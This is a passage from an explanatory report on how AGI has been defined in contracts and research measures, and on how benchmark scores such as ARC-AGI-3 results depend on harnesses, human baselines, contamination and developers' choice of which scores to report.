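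The test still leaves a lot for the judges to decide. A computer can check a formal proof and a lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but whether an unpublished book is good enough for a Pulitzer Prize is a matter of opinion, and even real prize juries disagree. An AI can fail two tasks and still pass, so it could skip the books and the screenplays, but then it would have to succeed at everything else, including the Nobel-worthy discoveries.

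Fifty-six combinations of tasks would meet the threshold of eight or more. Two systems could both pass with as few as six successes in common. As with the Metaculus criteria, the result is weak evidence of generality unless one system does all eight tasks.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and its largest corporate investor, Microsoft, had a much stronger reason to agree on what AGI meant, because for years Microsoft would have lost part of what it was paying for once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

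The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Valuable rights could therefore have depended on what the ambiguous word "most" meant.

In 2023 OpenAI said that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Two lawyers interviewed by VentureBeat called it unusual for a board to make such a decision, although one saw no legal obstacle. The clairvoyant could at least have looked up the board's decision. But OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because technology that counted as AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licence. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

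A later agreement reportedly added a financial condition. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, describes a requirement that the systems generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. In Willison's account of the same report, the systems only had to be *able* to generate those profits. Accountants can check whether profits were made, but judging whether a system could make them requires a forecast. Neither version measures generality, since a narrow product might earn $100 billion and a very general system might run at a loss.

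The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel or on the arrival of AGI:

- Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
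- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products no longer depended on AGI and ran through 2032. The announcement left out who would sit on the panel, who would choose them and what definition they would use. In a joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again didn't say what they were.

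An independent panel deals with the conflict of interest, but it doesn't make a vague definition any clearer. If the contract still used the charter's wording, the panel would have had to decide what "most" meant, and the outcome might have depended on who the members were.

On 27 April 2026, the companies removed the need for a decision. The amended agreement announced by OpenAI (2026) lets Microsoft keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms.

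| Arrangement | What would count | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI, through its board as of 2023 |
| Later agreement, as reported | The above, plus about $100 billion in returns | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies didn't publish | OpenAI, then an independent panel |
| April 2026 | Nothing, because the terms have fixed dates | Nobody |

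Neither announcement says outright that the AGI clause is gone. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Brockman supported that reading in September when he said AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

OpenAI said the new agreement was meant to provide "flexibility, certainty" and wider access to AI, and did not mention any problems with the definition. Other commercial reasons probably mattered too, since the amendment also let OpenAI sell its products through rival cloud companies. Even so, the new dates pass the clairvoyance test, which none of the earlier triggers did. They also don't depend on whether AGI is built. If OpenAI built a system next year that everyone agreed to call AGI, it would still owe Microsoft payments through 2030, up to the cap.

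## Measuring general intelligence by tests of many abilities

If researchers had an agreed test of general intelligence, OpenAI and Microsoft could have written it into their contract instead of appointing someone to decide. Such a test is hard to write because nobody can list everything a general system should be able to do, so an examiner has to pick a sample of tasks and decide how much each one counts. The decathlon has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its organisers chose ten events and a points table for each, and different choices might produce a different winner.

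Tests made for people also rely on a correlation between human abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe this correlation. An examiner can therefore learn something from a short test about many abilities it doesn't cover. A machine's abilities need not be correlated in this way, so it might do university mathematics but forget a conversation as soon as it ends.

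### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe any test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent acts again. Chess fits this description, and so does guessing how two coins will land. An agent's universal intelligence is

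Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
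- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Ordinary intelligence tests reward the same preference. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong.

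The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do only one complicated thing. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

No one can calculate Υ exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a result, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) identifies this "halting problem" as the reason K is incomputable. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only sample them.

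The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, because a program's length depends on the computer it is written for. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small relative to the length of a very long program. But 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the same agents can rank differently under two reference computers.

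Legg and Hutter meant to define intelligence and left practical tests for later. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets that definition either, but statisticians can look for particular patterns. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) agrees that Legg and Hutter's definition isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

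Even a perfect approximation of Υ would be poorly suited to forecasting AGI. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The jobs people do make up a tiny and complicated part of E, so a system could score well on Υ but be unable to do most of those jobs.

### Learning from little

Υ takes no account of how much help an agent had beforehand. A program might play a game brilliantly because it learns fast, or because its developers gave it millions of practice games. The AI researcher François Chollet wanted to separate these cases. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. His formula for reaching a chosen level of skill is

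I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (priors + experience)], where the sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to skill level θ.

Here θ is the level of skill, ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it, and P(C) is the probability of that course of training. The other three terms all concern the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system had before training.
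- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- GD, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that can't be derived from the system's starting state and the simplest behaviour that did perfectly in training.

Chollet describes GD as the share that is explained, but his formula gives the share that is not. He illustrates generalisation with a ten-year-old who has learned only what earned the most sweets so far. The child has done perfectly in training but would be badly prepared for the rest of life.

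Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.3. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other needs 0.9. The first scores 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 1, and the second scores 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5. The system that needed less experience counts as twice as intelligent on this task, although both now perform it equally well.

Chollet also sets conditions for comparing the intelligence, in his sense, of a machine and a person. Both must be able to learn the same range of tasks, and the examiner must compare how efficiently they reach the same level of skill rather than the highest level each can reach.

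Like Υ, the formula can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on shortest programs that can't be computed. Chollet hoped that researchers would find computable approximations, and he designed the ARC puzzles as a practical test. He says that the values ω remain subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, an evaluator would assign high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.

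Chollet's measure can give a very different answer from job-based definitions. If developers trained a system on examples of every kind of office work, it could take over those jobs and still score poorly, because little of its skill would come from adapting to anything new. Chollet did not claim to have found the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The measure is most useful for forecasting whether AI will cope with work that nobody trained it to do.

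### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

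The score has ten domains, each worth ten points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
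| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
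| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only those two models, so there is no official score for the much stronger models released since.

The framework specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can award a system points for the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to inflate by training on the questions, but two graders can reach different totals.

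Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights can change a model's score considerably. Three of the domains concern memory, and GPT-5 did poorly in all of them. If those three were merged into one and the resulting eight domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 65 per cent instead of 57.

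The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests, since a score of 100 per cent requires mastery of every tested area, which most people with a college degree could not achieve. The scale does not measure ability above that level. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so Astra could earn no more than that for solving research problems.

### Percentiles of people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring systems against the distribution of human performance instead. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, gives the thresholds for a general system, which has to meet them on most tasks:

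| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The framework put the general systems of about 2024 at "Emerging", the level below these. It rates narrow systems separately. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at the "Virtuoso" level for narrow systems.

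"Most tasks" has the same ambiguity as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to dividing systems into narrow and general, with nothing in between. They proposed five degrees of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, replaces "most tasks" with ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know and noticing your own mistakes) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list overlaps only partly with the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues, since it doesn't count speed as a faculty, which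 is a tenth of their score, and it includes attention and metacognition, for which their score has no domain.

The evaluation has three stages:

1. Examiners give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers, and an independent party should check both tasks and results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
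3. For each faculty, the examiners calculate the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

The meaning of a percentile depends on the comparison group. In the older framework, "skilled adults" are people with the relevant skill, so the median for surgery is the median surgeon. Most people in the newer sample have never performed surgery. A system could therefore outperform 99 per cent of the newer sample at a specialist task and still fall short of "Competent" in the older framework.

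Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but it doesn't follow for all ten together. Up to half the sample could beat the system at reasoning, other people could beat it at memory, and so on, until everyone beat it at something. The claim is much safer at the 99th percentile. At most 1 per cent of people would beat the system in each faculty, so at most 10 per cent would beat it in at least one, and it would match the rest in all ten.

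No real system has a published profile yet. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every ability would need "further scrutiny", because no sample of tasks captures everything that people can do.

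### One missing ability

Suppose one system scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage, while a second system scores 90 per cent in all ten. The first can do everything a well-educated adult can do, except tasks that require remembering something from yesterday. To find the systems' percentiles, assume that in each domain a score of 100 beats 95 per cent of people, a score of 90 beats 60 per cent, the median person scores 85, and nobody scores zero.

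| Rule | Nine at 100, one at 0 | All ten at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Minimum | 0 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Above the human median in all ten? | No | Yes |
| At the 90th percentile or higher in most? | Yes | No |

The average doesn't distinguish the two systems. By the minimum, the first system is at the very start and the second is near the end. Under the percentile rules, which one is ahead depends on whether a system has to pass in all ten domains or only in most.

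With domain scores capped at 100, the average and the minimum both reach 100 only when every domain does. Until then, extrapolating them can give very different dates. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the average rose by 30 points, and a straight line through those two scores reaches 100 in early 2029. The lowest domain score was zero both times, so a straight line through it stays at zero. Two scores are far too few for a real forecast, but the example shows how much a forecast date can depend on the rule for combining abilities.

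Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p).

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, Fourati uses the formula's limit, which is the geometric mean of the ten scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati considers the minimum impractical because it ignores all progress outside the weakest domain, and instead averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent, the total that Fourati used, to 24 per cent.

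By the same method, the invented system with no memory scores about 38 per cent, but this depends partly on how Fourati treats zeros. As with pooled odds, a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. The invented system's geometric mean is 25 per cent if that number is a millionth of full marks, and 63 per cent if it is a hundredth. The result more than doubles, though hardly anyone would care whether a system remembers a millionth or a hundredth of what it should.

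Fourati also points out that the lower totals are closer to the models' results on two difficult reasoning tests. That is weak support, because there is no reason percentages on different tests should match.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities instead of a single total. Every family must pass a set threshold before the system reaches the next level, so a strength in one family cannot hide a weakness in another, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

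Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection with almost the same example, a system that scores 90 per cent but has no long-term memory. They say this "amnesia" would severely limit the system, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine constrained by its weakest parts, a comparison that supports using the minimum score much better than it supports the average they chose.

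Whether one ability *should* make up for another depends on the event being forecast. Developers already work around poor memory by giving a model a very long text to read or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that long texts are expensive and don't scale to work that depends on weeks of accumulated context, which is a good reason to measure memory separately. But an employer who wants the accounts done won't mind if the system reads last month's notes every morning, provided the accounts are right and the cost is acceptable. A forecast of automation should therefore count a workaround that does the job, though a forecast of human-like cognition may not.

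### Human tests given to machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists have spent decades checking this for people, but their results may not carry over to AI. If someone listens to twelve digits and repeats them in order, the examiner learns something about their working memory. A language model may still have the digits in its input when it answers, so the same result could show little more than an ability to copy.

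*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that standardised tests make the procedure reproducible, but points out that this doesn't establish either construct validity for machines or "measurement invariance", which means that the same score indicates the same level of ability in different groups. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a similar problem with defining intelligence by IQ scores. On that definition, an AI that scores 130 is about as intelligent as a person who scores 130, whatever else either of them can do. The comparison is uncertain even between generations of people, because average IQ scores have risen over the years and many scholars believe they have risen faster than intelligence itself.

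One reply is to design the tests more carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to detect systems that have memorised the answers, and they usually treat a good score on an existing set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty, so that a quirk in one format doesn't decide the result. They also note that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

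These precautions remove some misleading results, but they don't show that a machine's score means the same as a person's. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities with no human equivalent. For instance, language models take in text without having to see or hear it.

Forecasters may not need measurement invariance. A memory score would still be useful if systems that scored higher could also be trusted with longer projects, even if "memory" worked differently in machines and people. Researchers could check this by comparing faculty scores with results on real work. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some kinds of work, but say researchers still need to demonstrate those links. Until then, a high cognitive profile is weak evidence that a system can do any particular job.

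### Is there anything single to track?

An AI has a jagged profile if it is far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. If AI stays jagged, there is perhaps no single amount of "general intelligence" that could rise towards human level. A forecaster could then predict an AI's mathematical ability, memory or social skills separately, but an overall score would only reflect the weights someone chose.

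Krakauer treated AI models as if they were people taking a set of tests, and looked for a single quantity that could account for their scores. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, with many scores missing. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation, which suggests that the five benchmarks largely measured the same thing. In people, a single factor explains far less of the variation in test scores.

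A single factor may now explain less of the variation in models' scores than it once did. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length improved at some tasks more than others. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change.

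Another explanation for the high figures is that later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Many models also learn from much the same text. Krakauer cites a larger study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which found that one factor explained about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac thought the results reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

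Models can have a jagged profile of abilities even when their scores share a strong common factor. Correlations depend on differences between models, so an ability on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and Krakauer's benchmarks didn't test memory over days. One factor could therefore explain nearly all the variation in the scores while all the models lacked an ability that most people have.

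Hendrycks and colleagues think workarounds can make intelligence look too jagged to understand, and that testing each ability separately makes the pattern clear. This answers the claim that jaggedness makes AI impossible to measure, but it doesn't provide a single quantity. Burnell and colleagues don't try to provide one, since their method produces ten percentiles.

Forecasters can still turn a profile into a date by asking when the last ability will reach the required level. That date depends heavily on whether the abilities improve together. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 90 per cent chance of reaching human level by 2035. The chance that all ten do so is also 90 per cent if they depend on the same advances and succeed or fail together, but only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) if they are independent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance for each ability and still disagree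 about AGI, because one expects memory to improve along with everything else and the other thinks it needs a separate breakthrough.

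## Test conditions that change an AI system's score

Forecasters who track a single ability still need its scores to be comparable across tests. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and published two headline scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model and puzzles were the same, and the main difference was the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use during a test.

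### What the puzzles ask

Each puzzle is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few buttons or click on a square, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this formula for each completed level:

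level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number in the human baseline. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An AI that finishes every level but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, so Astra's 62.7 per cent doesn't mean it solved 62.7 per cent of the games.

To save money, the testers stop an AI once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an AI that needs that many actions to finish a level earns at most 4 per cent of the credit for it. But if stopping also ends the game, the AI loses the credit for every later level. In a game with five levels weighted from 1 to 5, an AI that needs six times the baseline on level 2 and matches it on the others would score 87 per cent without the limit, and 7 per cent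 if the limit ended the game.

### What the adapter changed

Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they act. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

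GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both settings on, the model also produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. The harness's builders had worked with a few of the public games, and their strategies didn't carry over reliably. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after seeing OpenAI's results, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings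 that any customer can use.

ARC Prize now labels two conditions. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

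| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 per cent, $26,098 | 98.6 per cent, $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent, $37,317 | 98.4 per cent, $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 per cent, $40,705 | 99.9 per cent, $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent, $48,090 | 98.4 per cent, $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 per cent, $38,166 | 98.0 per cent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 per cent, $49,791 | 96.7 per cent, $23,457 |

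The two headline scores come from different rows. At the same effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to 81 at "low". With the Standard harness, the model unexpectedly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all twelve of these runs cost more. If each run covered all 55 games in the hidden set, the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $475 per game and the one that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $342. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

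### Which score to use

The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same simple interface. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. Customers get that memory with the product, so a forecast about automating jobs should normally use the adapter's score.

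The Standard harness is a better basis for comparing developers, but the same interface affects some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning removes information they were trained to use.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in July and scored only 38.3 per cent, though on the public games rather than the hidden ones. The newer model probably accounts for most of the difference between that score and 99.9 per cent.

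ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed its human baseline for efficiency and represented "meaningful progress towards generalization". It also noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score wouldn't prove AGI.

The harness also changes which company is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores for newer models under both conditions. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but its figures for the other two models match their adapter scores.

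| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 per cent | 70.3 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 per cent | 81.2 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 per cent | 49.8 per cent |

The results page is risky to use for a trend because its single ARC-AGI-3 column mixes the two conditions. It lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, from the official harness of the time, and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September, from the adapter. That is a rise of 92 points in two months, but the rise was 55 points under ARC Prize's provider-neutral testing. In November, even GPT-6.2 Astra was still 30 points short of 100 per cent under that testing.

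Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built for the ARC-AGI-3 competition that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It ran a freely available model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The score is higher than Astra's 62.7 per cent, but it doesn't show that the free model is more capable than Astra. The score also reflects the agents' files of confirmed rules and reusable scripts, and Frieder's tuning of the whole system for these puzzles.

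### Human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system. In a 2025 position paper, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 such baselines and argued that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI. A reader needs to know at least who took the test, how many of them there were and what incentive they had to try hard.

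ARC-AGI-3 does better than most on these points. The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with ten people attempting each game. It paid them $115 to $140 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. By contrast, the human scores for the hidden tasks in the first ARC benchmark came from two people, who got 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

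The summary of Astra's results misstates the baseline. It says that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96 per cent of levels, but the body of the same post explains that the median covers only players who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. By the paper's rule, the baseline is the third-best result, or 40 actions. The median tester in this example didn't finish, so Astra beat a tougher standard than the summary suggests.

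The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two of the ten people solved each game. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. A forecaster who takes 48 per cent as human level will expect AI to reach that level sooner than one who takes 100 per cent.

The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games without trying, but didn't say how many. The human testers played in an app, while the models received each frame as text. In a separate test, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own maze solver and planning programs. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

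### Leaked test items

A score can overstate a system's ability if the system saw the test items, or very similar ones, during training. Researchers call this contamination. Sarma and colleagues say there is evidence of contamination across widely used benchmarks.

ARC Prize keeps 110 of its 135 games private. It uses half of these to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the developers' servers. The developers must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible. It reserves the other half for the competition and shares those games with only a few trusted parties.

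Training can weaken a test even if none of its hidden items leak. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers to the right colours, such as 3 to green. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles in training, though not that it knew the hidden answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that little in the hidden set is new to them.

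Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a system's scores on public and hidden items. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* makes this comparison for the first ARC benchmark. The program that won the 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on the public tasks and 17 per cent on the hidden ones, Claude 3.5 scored 21 and 14, and a system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42 and 43. ARC Prize says the hidden tasks were also harder, so contamination may not account for all of the drop in the first two systems' scores.

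The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 paper says that the public games are materially easier than the hidden ones, but its testing policy says that they are harder than the hidden games used for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones with the official harness, which is consistent with the paper. Someone who relied on the policy could mistake an ordinary difference in difficulty for a sign of contamination.

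### Scores that developers choose

Developers can also submit a version of a model for testing that they never release to the public. In April 2025 Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a leaderboard on which visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second. The version that Meta had released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it later.

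Developers have sometimes reported much higher scores than independent testers found. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and got about 10 per cent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Cases like this attract attention because the gap is large, so they can't be used to estimate the usual gap.

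Test settings need checking even when the tester is independent. ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests, and the two scores were still 37 points apart. It also picked the best of six effort levels for each headline score. Choosing the best of several runs inflates a score even when nobody intends to mislead. If six settings each had a true score of 50 per cent, with random variation of about 3 points, the highest of the six measured scores would average nearly 54 per cent.

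Published figures can also change. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its metrics after launching Astra, so forecasters should record the date of any score they take from a developer's announcement.

The table lists what a result needs to state before someone can reuse it in a forecast, with Astra's higher score as the example.

| What to state | Astra's 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|
| System version | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort |
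| Harness | Provider Adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction |
| Tools | No code execution or web search, under ARC Prize's default policy |
| Spending per task | About $342 per game at retail prices, if the run covered all 55 games |
| Number of attempts | One run, the best of six effort levels |
| Baseline group | Members of the public who completed the level, out of ten who tried each game |
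| Who ran the test | ARC Prize, using memory features designed by OpenAI |

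## Common scales for AI capability

Even a fully documented score describes only one system on one test. To see a trend, a forecaster needs scores for many systems on the same scale over several years, and few benchmarks last that long. Sarma and colleagues say leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, and scores start again near zero.

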